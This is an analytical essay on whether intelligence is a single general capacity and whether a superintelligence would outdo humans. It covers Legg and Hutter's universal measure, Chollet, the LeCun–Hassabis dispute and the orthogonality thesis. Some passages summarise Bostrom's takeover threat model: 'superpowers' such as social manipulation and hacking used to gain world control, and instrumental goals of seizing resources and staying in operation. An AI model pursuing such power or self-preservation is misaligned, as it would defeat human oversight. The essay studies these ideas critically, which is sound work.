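# Intelligence as a general capacity to achieve goals, and whether superintelligence would surpass humans in science, manufacturing, strategy and social skill

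## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), *intelligence* usually means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is broader than skill at puzzles or book learning. Virologists, generals and salespeople all use it, and a machine could too. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many arguments about where AI is heading, both hopeful and fearful, rest on the assumption that a superintelligence would outdo people in science, manufacturing, strategy and social skill because it would have more of the general ability that lets humans do these things.

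In the same literature, an *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal, such as a person, a chess program or, loosely, a company. Its *environment* is everything it interacts with, including what determines whether its actions succeed or fail. A salesperson's environment includes customers and their moods, rival firms and the commission scheme.

### The three steps

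The argument has three steps, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

The claim starts from the idea that intelligence is a single general capacity. *General intelligence* is ability that carries over to many different tasks, including new ones, so that whatever helps a mind plan a bridge also helps it plan an election campaign. If that is right, it makes sense to say that one mind has more of it than another, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put the idea into a formula in 2007. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They accept that some agents succeed at a broader range of goals than others, but argue that nobody can reduce this breadth to one number without choosing arbitrarily how much each task counts.

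In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" here to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he sees no paradox in a brilliant machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on one island. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an older tradition in ethics, going back to Kant, expects better reasoning to bring better morals. This dispute is about what a superintelligence would do with its abilities, and has little bearing on how great those abilities would be.

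The last step says that an agent with far more of this capacity would surpass humans in all four areas. This is partly a claim about the world, since it requires that there be room to do much better than people do and that thinking be what is in short supply. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted this in a review of Bostrom's book, which Katja Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse.

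If intelligence is not one capacity, a machine might still beat people in all four areas by having four separate skills. Its success at science would then be no reason to expect success at persuasion, and each area would need its own evidence. A machine could also be far ahead of people in general intelligence but make little difference in a factory where the slow part is waiting for metal to cool. Writers do not always distinguish general intelligence from skill in particular areas or from practical effect. The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom's book moves among three conceptions of intelligence and spends little space defining any of them.

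### From Good to Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The definition covers every intellectual activity, but on Good's reasoning a machine that was superb at designing machines and hopeless at conversation could start the same process. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

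*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outclasses even the most gifted people in nearly every field, and gives scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill as examples. Bostrom's 2014 book keeps the definition broad but doesn't list example fields, describing a superintelligence as far ahead of human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that only plays chess doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays. The term can also apply within a single domain. *AI as IA* (2025) gives as examples Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go.

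Bostrom thought that no test score could convey what a superintelligence would be able to do. If a test gave a future AI an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what else it could do, or even whether it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it might only have methods for solving test questions. So Bostrom listed six tasks that would matter to a machine trying to gain control of the world, and called outstanding ability at any of them a "superpower".

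| Superpower | Skills it covers | Nearest of the four areas |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving minds | Science |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Strategy |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion, rhetoric | Social skill |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Engineering, in the service of strategy |
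| Technology research | Designing and modelling advanced technology | Science, and the design side of manufacturing |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Manufacturing, in part |

The fit is loose because Bostrom chose the tasks for their use in a struggle for power. His list omits cosmology, teaching, consoling and leading a team. Manufacturing fits worst, because the economic superpower covers intellectual work and nothing on the list is skill at running a production line. Bostrom did not think this would hold a superintelligence back for long. He thought it could start with a screen and one pliable human helper and work its way up to building its own equipment, which is a claim about factories and materials as much as about minds.

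Bostrom gives two reasons to expect the six skills to occur together, and neither requires a single underlying capacity. First, each task, done well enough, draws on the rest. An engineering machine, for example, has to interpret what its users want, foresee how a design will behave outside the laboratory, and get hold of parts. Second, a machine good at improving minds could give itself whatever skills it lacked. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a very large collective of human-like minds that was hugely productive but poor at strategy.

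### Faster, more numerous, or better

A mind can be ahead of ours in more than one way, and Bostrom distinguishes three.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Even at ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, so Bostrom supposes that the mind would prefer to work with digital objects.

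A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If at least one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time. This assumes that discoveries keep pace with the number of people able to make them. A reader replying to *Superintelligence 5*, another of Grace's posts, doubted this because there are perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers now as in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. Others answered that earlier generations had already made the easier discoveries. Nobody in the exchange had data that could distinguish between the two explanations.

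A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter in kind. This is the hardest of the three to picture, since nobody has met a mind better than the best human ones. Bostrom therefore argues from minds that lack abilities most humans have. Chimpanzees and dolphins do not learn complex language however long people train them, and adding more animals would not help. Some people cannot recognize a simple tune but are normal in nearly every other way, which suggests that certain talents depend on dedicated circuits in the brain. There may therefore be talents that no human has, and a machine with a few of them could solve problems that no number of ordinary people could.

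The forms suit different work. Extra minds help most when people can do and check parts of a job separately. Speed also helps when each step has to wait for the one before. In Grace's example, one person working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side are only a little quicker than one. Bostrom expects digital minds to have advantages of all three kinds. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Software is easy to copy, and the copies can share goals and memories in a way human colleagues cannot.

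### Surpassing whom?

Definitions of superintelligence differ on which humans it must surpass. Good compares it with any one person, however clever. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom also uses individual brains as the yardstick. He says that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, partly because they do many things worse than a single person does, such as holding a conversation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at the best that a large, well-coordinated group of experts drawn from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve. Bostrom's 2014 book sets a still higher bar for what it calls superpowers. An agent has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

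Superintelligence can also be compared with people who use AI tools. Good thought that until an ultraintelligent machine arrived, humans and computers working closely together would probably do the best intellectual work. Bostrom's "human baseline" is an ordinary adult with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country in about 2014. Someone working with the AI of 2026 is a much stronger opponent than that adult.

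To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a machine designing an airliner has the skill of a good aerospace engineer, works a hundred times as fast, and never stops. In a day it would do 2,400 hours' worth of engineering, 300 times as much as one engineer working eight hours.

Against a manufacturer with 5,000 engineers, who put in 40,000 hours a day between them, it is well behind on volume. It may still win on parts of the job where each decision depends on the last, and it wastes no time in meetings, but a sensible bet would be on the company. Now run fifty copies of the machine. They do 120,000 hours of work a day, three times what the company manages, and the bet changes although no single copy has become any cleverer. Put the fifty copies up against all of humanity, with say half a million aerospace engineers, and they are behind again by a factor of more than thirty. (No such army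 of engineers has ever worked on one aircraft, so this opponent exists only on paper.)

Finally, suppose the company also uses the same fifty copies. It then has everything the machines have, plus 5,000 experienced people. The machines alone would do better only if those people slowed the work down more than they improved it. Whoever does the design, someone still has to build a prototype and fly it, and a hundred hours of test flying can't be sped up.

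### The general factor

The best-known evidence that intelligence is one thing comes from human test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in nearly every kind of mental test. For example, people who score high on vocabulary also tend to score high on mental arithmetic and on rotating shapes in the head. The *general factor*, or *g*, is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this pattern. In the simplest model, a person's score on a test equals the test's *loading* (how strongly it reflects *g*) times the person's level of *g*, plus a part specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings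 of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Across a varied set of tests, *g* typically accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the differences in scores.

The factor describes how people differ from one another, and does not show that a single mechanism underlies each person's thinking. Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears if the mind has many small independent abilities and every test draws on a large number of them. The correlations also describe only the population in which they were measured. In humans, a high score on pattern puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is a fact about one species. A language model can beat the human average on such puzzles without having those wider abilities. They expect AI to have an *uneven profile*, far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

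### What could count as evidence

No existing system clearly meets Bostrom's definition, so nobody can settle the question by looking at one. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the assumptions behind the superintelligence story have not been investigated in detail, despite some efforts. But there is a good deal of indirect evidence, of several kinds.

Theory can establish whether a single scale of intelligence is coherent and whether some feats are impossible for any mind, but not how much better than today's engineers a real aircraft designer could be. Records of human lives link test scores to careers and inventions, but they cover a narrow range of minds, all with the same kind of brain. Tests and contests measure machines directly. However, they favour tasks with clear scoring, and the opponent is usually one person rather than an organization. Controlled experiments are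 the best way to find out whether a machine's words changed somebody's mind, though most are short and have little at stake for the participants.

A discovery made by an AI proves that an AI can make such a discovery, but doesn't show how often the same system failed at similar problems. Industrial practice covers physical work, which the other kinds of evidence mostly miss, but a factory may not use a capable robot simply because wages are low. Only expert forecasts address superintelligence directly, but they are opinions, and their value depends on how accurate earlier forecasts were.

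## Can general intelligence be defined and measured on one scale?

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the most developed attempt to put every possible agent on one scale. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog, a fly and a chess computer. IQ was unsuitable because it only measures people relative to other people. They condensed experts' definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then translated that phrase into mathematics piece by piece.

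### The Legg–Hutter measure

At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The reward takes the place of a goal, so nobody has to explain the task to the agent, which helps when the agent can't understand instructions, as with a fly.

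V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round after that. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 it trails by 900 to 936. Legg and Hutter avoid picking a time horizon by admitting only environments whose rewards never sum to more than 1. Each environment then sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

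They include every environment that a computer program could simulate, with chance events allowed. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes environment μ on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealized general-purpose computer. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, since a very short program can print it. A long string of coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight. The score of agent π, written Υ(π), is

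Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should choose 10, so they weight environments so that choosing the simpler pattern succeeds on average.

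*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to set the weights. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that the environments in this measure serve as test questions, and that longer programs produce harder ones. Because the measure gives longer programs less weight, a lucky first move in a trivial game can count for more than good play in a very difficult one.

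Legg and Hutter work out roughly where some simple agents would rank. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. So does Deep Blue, because chess is only one environment with a small weight and the program can do nothing in the others. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action has earned rewards after which observation ranks above Deep Blue. A learner that also remembers the previous round ranks higher, because only it can handle an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. An agent that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still, because it will climb a playground slide to get the reward for sliding down.

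AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the top score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer can run it. Even with the top score, AIXI would not necessarily perform best on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of our world do better in it.

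Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank on their scale, so there is no human score to compare a superintelligence with. They suggest that people may not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialized for handling information from the human senses. They cannot check this by calculation, because the measure depends on K, which no program can compute in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

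### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as an instruction can take one word in one language and a paragraph in another. The choice of machine can therefore change which of two agents is rated more intelligent. For example, if there are only three environments, agent A might earn full reward in the first and nothing in the other two, while agent B does the opposite.

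| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Bits on machine 1 | Weight on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score of A | | | | 0.5 | | 0.125 |
| Score of B | | | | 0.375 | | 0.75 |

On machine 1, A scores higher than B, 0.5 to 0.375. On machine 2, B scores higher, 0.75 to 0.125, although both agents behave as before.

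A theorem limits how much changing machines can alter the weights, but the limit can be large. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, which changes the weights by at most a fixed factor. With a ten-bit translator, a weight can change by a factor of up to 1,024, and two bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that agents' relative intelligence could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

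Hibbard showed that without such a limit, any single environment can dominate the measure. For chess, Hibbard's method gives a machine on which the one-digit program "1" runs chess, while every other environment needs a program that begins with a long row of zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half, and with eleven zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than a thousandth. Measured with that machine, Deep Blue is more intelligent than any human being, or any other agent that plays noticeably worse chess.

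Hutter, who helped devise the measure, went further with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI needs a reference machine of its own to decide which environments are likely. Leike and Hutter gave it one that puts a lot of weight on a world where any departure from a fixed policy means zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as it expects a little reward from it. If the policy is terrible, AIXI scores close to the minimum on the measure.

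Leike and Hutter also kept AIXI the same and changed the scoring. Suppose one environment has a weight of 0.999, and in it AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever while any other first move leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999. With a suitable machine, any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

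The problem is specific to agents that act, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts with systems that only predict. A predictor with an odd reference machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes before the data correct it. An agent that believes disaster lies behind a certain door never opens that door, so it never gets the evidence that could correct its belief.

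These machines are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter say such machines should count as unnatural. But nobody has found a rule for picking out the natural ones. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to do so by measuring how easily each machine imitates the others, and proved that this method gives no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem either, because the standard machine must still be chosen.

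Hibbard proposed giving up on neutrality. He would write the environments in an ordinary programming language, set a minimum and a maximum length for the programs, and use numerical quantities because physics uses them. The test environments would then resemble our world. This seems sensible, but it means people decide what the scale measures.

### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that the *no free lunch* theorems, a set of mathematical results from the 1990s, rule out general intelligence. David Wolpert proved the best known of them. The theorems show that every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

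For example, suppose a learner sees the first nine digits of a ten-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the last. Of the 1,024 possible strings, exactly two begin with any given nine digits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. If all the strings are equally likely, any method of guessing is right half the time, even when the nine digits are 010101010, because the pattern gives no information about the next digit.

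*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that the no-free-lunch theorem's assumption already implies that past data carry no information about future data. Legg and Hutter reply to the critics that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. Hibbard adapted their measure to finite machines that never return to an earlier state, gave equal weight to all machines of the same size, and proved that every agent then gets the same score. A measure of intelligence can distinguish between agents only if it gives more weight to environments in which the past is some guide to the future.

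Our world appears to be one of those. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so data picked at random from all possible data would hardly ever compress by much. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real data compress a great deal, and that very different kinds of data share some structure. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of figures, such as records of airline delays and of clicks on web pages, as images and used them to train neural networks of a type designed for photographs. The tables contain nothing like a picture, but the networks learned from them well enough for Goldblum and colleagues to prove guarantees about their accuracy on new cases. They also found that the language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and that even untrained networks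 with random settings did so.

They conclude that one flexible learner with a bias toward simplicity can do well in many fields. The evidence comes from classifying and predicting with data already collected, which is quite different from running a factory or conducting a negotiation. It also does not show that a general learner would beat a system built for one field. The theorem does establish that every learner relies on assumptions and does badly in worlds where those assumptions are false. This is true of people and would be true of a superintelligence, but it does not determine how far one could be ahead of the other in this world.

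### Measuring how fast an agent learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that performance is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building knowledge into a system or giving it enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of it opening to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

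Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task in some chosen range, his formula takes

value of the task × skill reached × (generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

and averages the results, allowing for the fact that training can go in different ways. *Priors* are the part of the solution that the system contained before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it received during training. *Generalization difficulty*, a number from 0 to 1, is how far the solution has to go beyond what the starting system and the training examples already supply.

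Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.4, and set the value and the skill to 1. Both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.6. The first scores 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the second scores 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. (The numbers are invented. Nobody can compute the real ones exactly, since they rest on the same shortest-program lengths as Legg and Hutter's.)

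Chollet acknowledges that the value given to each task is a matter of choice. He rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of a single absolute scale and thinks a test should use human tasks and human starting knowledge. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so their scores would show a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest athlete would soon die on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

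To put the definition into practice, Chollet devised ARC, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The more intelligent system by Chollet's definition may not be the one that would win. A machine that had to study every chemistry paper ever written before it became the world's best chemist would be an inefficient learner, but it would still be better at chemistry than any person. Learning speed matters more where data are scarce, as with a new disease or an enemy's new tactic, so a slow learner could lose to people in those cases despite its enormous skill elsewhere. But Chollet sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit, and he says that machines might exceed it.

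### LeCun, Hassabis and whether humans are general

The dispute about generality became a public quarrel in December 2025. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reported that LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people are highly specialized and seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. He gave the example of chess, saying humans are terrible at it because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

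Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that the brain's basic design can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

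Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out his side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess for a human but not objectively good, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. They accept for the sake of argument that a brain with unlimited time and memory could compute anything, but argue that real brains, which have limited amounts of both, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

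Goldfeder and colleagues have the better argument on this point. With unlimited time and memory, an old laptop is universal too. A person could in principle imitate a superintelligence with pencil and paper, but would not live long enough to complete its first thought. Hassabis's argument shows at most that humans may be able to solve any computable problem given unlimited time and memory. But who designs a vaccine first depends on speed and memory, which his argument sets aside.

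Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They leave open which tasks count as useful, so the problem of how to weight different tasks remains.

They also argue that specialized systems will outperform general ones. With a fixed supply of energy, a system that has to learn everything has less for each task than one that learns only a few. Training on several tasks at once can also make a network worse at some of them. They would therefore use one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. But they allow that one system could match the specialists by containing them and sending each problem to the right one. From the outside, such a system is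 a single agent that is good at many things.

Their energy argument is about generalist machines competing with specialist machines, while the claim about superintelligence is about how machines compare with people. A general system could be worse at protein folding than a dedicated program and still be far better at it than any biochemist. LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the word "general" and about how to build such systems, but neither denies that machines could eventually outperform people in all areas.

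### Was Stalin the most intelligent person ever?

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would then be the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks the definition confuses intelligence with power. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died a pauper. Power in the real world, in Patel's view, comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

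The objection works against a loose reading of the definition, on which whoever has achieved the most is the most intelligent. Legg and Hutter had already rejected such readings. They remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They also describe a game in which a stranger points to a series of $10 notes, asks "Yes or no?" each time, and hands over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note a sensible player always says yes, and the thirteenth yes gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. On their account, intelligence lies in taking the actions that are most *likely* to succeed across many environments, whereas a single career is only one environment, with one outcome that depends partly on chance.

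The formal measure also treats the secret police and the Red Army as part of the environment, and every agent meets the same environments from the same starting position. The natural way to repair the verbal definition is to do the same, and compare what agents achieve when they have equal money, rank, reputation and allies. The computer scientist John McCarthy had something similar in mind when he called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Stalin would still do well on such a test in one respect, because he was a cobbler's son who outmanoeuvred better-known rivals for control of the party. But he would get no credit for what he could do afterwards by signing an order, and there is no reason to expect much from him in a physics laboratory.

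"Equal resources" has to mean resources outside the agent. If it also covered computing power, a machine that needed a whole data centre to outthink one person might be rated less intelligent than that person. Legg and Hutter object to any such rule. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Copies of a machine are a harder case, because a test that sets thousands of them against one person compares a group with an individual.

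Assuming equal resources rescues the definition, but people and machines won't have equal resources in real life. A machine could be better than any politician at reading people and making plans, and still have no office, no voters and no legal right to sign a contract. Patel does not deny that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but he doubts that training AI on economically valuable tasks such as coding produces them. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone in ordinary commercial ways, without any single AI outthinking the world.

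One reader replied that thousands of near-identical AI copies with shared goals could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's skill with people, while human groups have to find those abilities in different people. This is a reason to think such a group could win authority over time, but it doesn't show that people would grant it or how long that would take.

### Superiority without a scale

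A third agent, C, that earned full reward in all three environments of the example would score 0.875 on both machines and beat A and B. It would also beat them on any other machine, because an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some ranks higher whatever the weights. The choice of machine can change the ranking of two agents only when each does better than the other in some environment. Similarly, a superintelligence that surpassed people in science, manufacturing, strategy and social skill would rank above them across those four areas under any weighting, so the claim that it would surpass them in all four doesn't depend on a universal scale.

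One agent can be called more capable than another in every area only if the list of areas is limited. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does better than another across *all* computable environments, because for any policy, however foolish, there is an environment that gives full reward to agents that follow it and none to agents that deviate. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" excludes such environments, which are irrelevant to arguments about real machines.

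Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale is strongest when each of two systems is better than the other at some tasks. If one way of weighting abilities, which they call Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y, about as plausible, that gives a very different figure. There may be no fact about whether a machine that writes superb proofs but cannot tidy a kitchen is more intelligent than a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that without a single ordering of systems by intelligence, it makes little sense to say that intelligence is growing exponentially, because there is no single quantity to graph.

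This undermines arguments that treat intelligence as a single quantity that improves every skill as it increases. Someone who argues that a machine a thousand times more intelligent than us must be overwhelmingly persuasive has assumed that intelligence can be measured on one scale, and that a given increase on that scale produces a predictable increase in persuasiveness. Researchers can test many AI systems to measure whether skill in one area goes with skill in another.

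Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as the two have different architectures, which directly contradicts the claim of superiority. Their reasoning explains why a machine's abilities would be uneven by human standards, but uneven abilities could still all exceed the human level. It does not explain why the weakest abilities should stay below that level while the rest improve.

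## Does intelligence serve any goal?

In Legg and Hutter's measure, the reward can stand for anything, so the same skill at learning and planning counts as intelligence whether it helps to cure a disease or to spread one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued similarly about minds in general. If intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, more or less every point would represent an agent that could exist. He called this the orthogonality thesis because orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes.

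If the thesis is true, high ability alone does not guarantee that a machine will have good goals. The thesis has no bearing on how capable a machine can become.

The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. Bostrom allows that a very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, an Oxford colleague of Bostrom's, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but concedes that its literal wording is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

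### Possible, buildable or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The *possibility claim* is that a highly intelligent agent with almost any final goal could exist. The *construction claim* is that anyone able to build such an agent could give it almost any final goal. The *training claim* is that the methods developers actually use tend to produce highly capable systems with many different goals, so we can infer little about a system's goals from its ability.

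Bostrom argues for the possibility claim, and notes in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice. The forum essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that readers treat "possible" as "likely". Its author polled readers on what the thesis implied, and 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the thesis's name is easy to misread.

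*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This would be true even if 99 in 100 such systems cared about human welfare. The hundredth might be dangerous because of its *instrumental goals*, which are the goals an agent pursues as means to its final goal. For many different final goals, these would include acquiring resources and staying in operation.

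### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom thinks people misjudge the range of possible minds because they have met only one kind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical in design. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, since searching for a good plan is the same sort of work whatever the goal.

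The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On his view, a person who learns that the building is on fire leaves only because they also want to live. If Hume was right, his view answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at certain beliefs, for instance about right and wrong, that would change what it wanted.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three other ways the thesis could be true. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. An opponent can dispute each of these, for example by insisting that nobody could understand the world thoroughly and miss the moral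 facts. But any one of them would be enough for Bostrom, so the opponent has to rule out all three.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom answers that the man may still be an excellent planner, able to schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays, and so highly intelligent in the sense at issue. Similarly, a machine could plan superbly but lack the faculties needed to grasp moral truths. This makes the thesis true partly by definition, but the definition covers the abilities that determine whether a machine succeeds at what it attempts.

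### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong starts with AIXI, the idealized agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's scale. AIXI maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, and any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, so in theory there is a supremely intelligent agent for every measurable goal. Since no real computer can run AIXI, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. Although the designer is imaginary, any machine it succeeded in designing would be physically possible.

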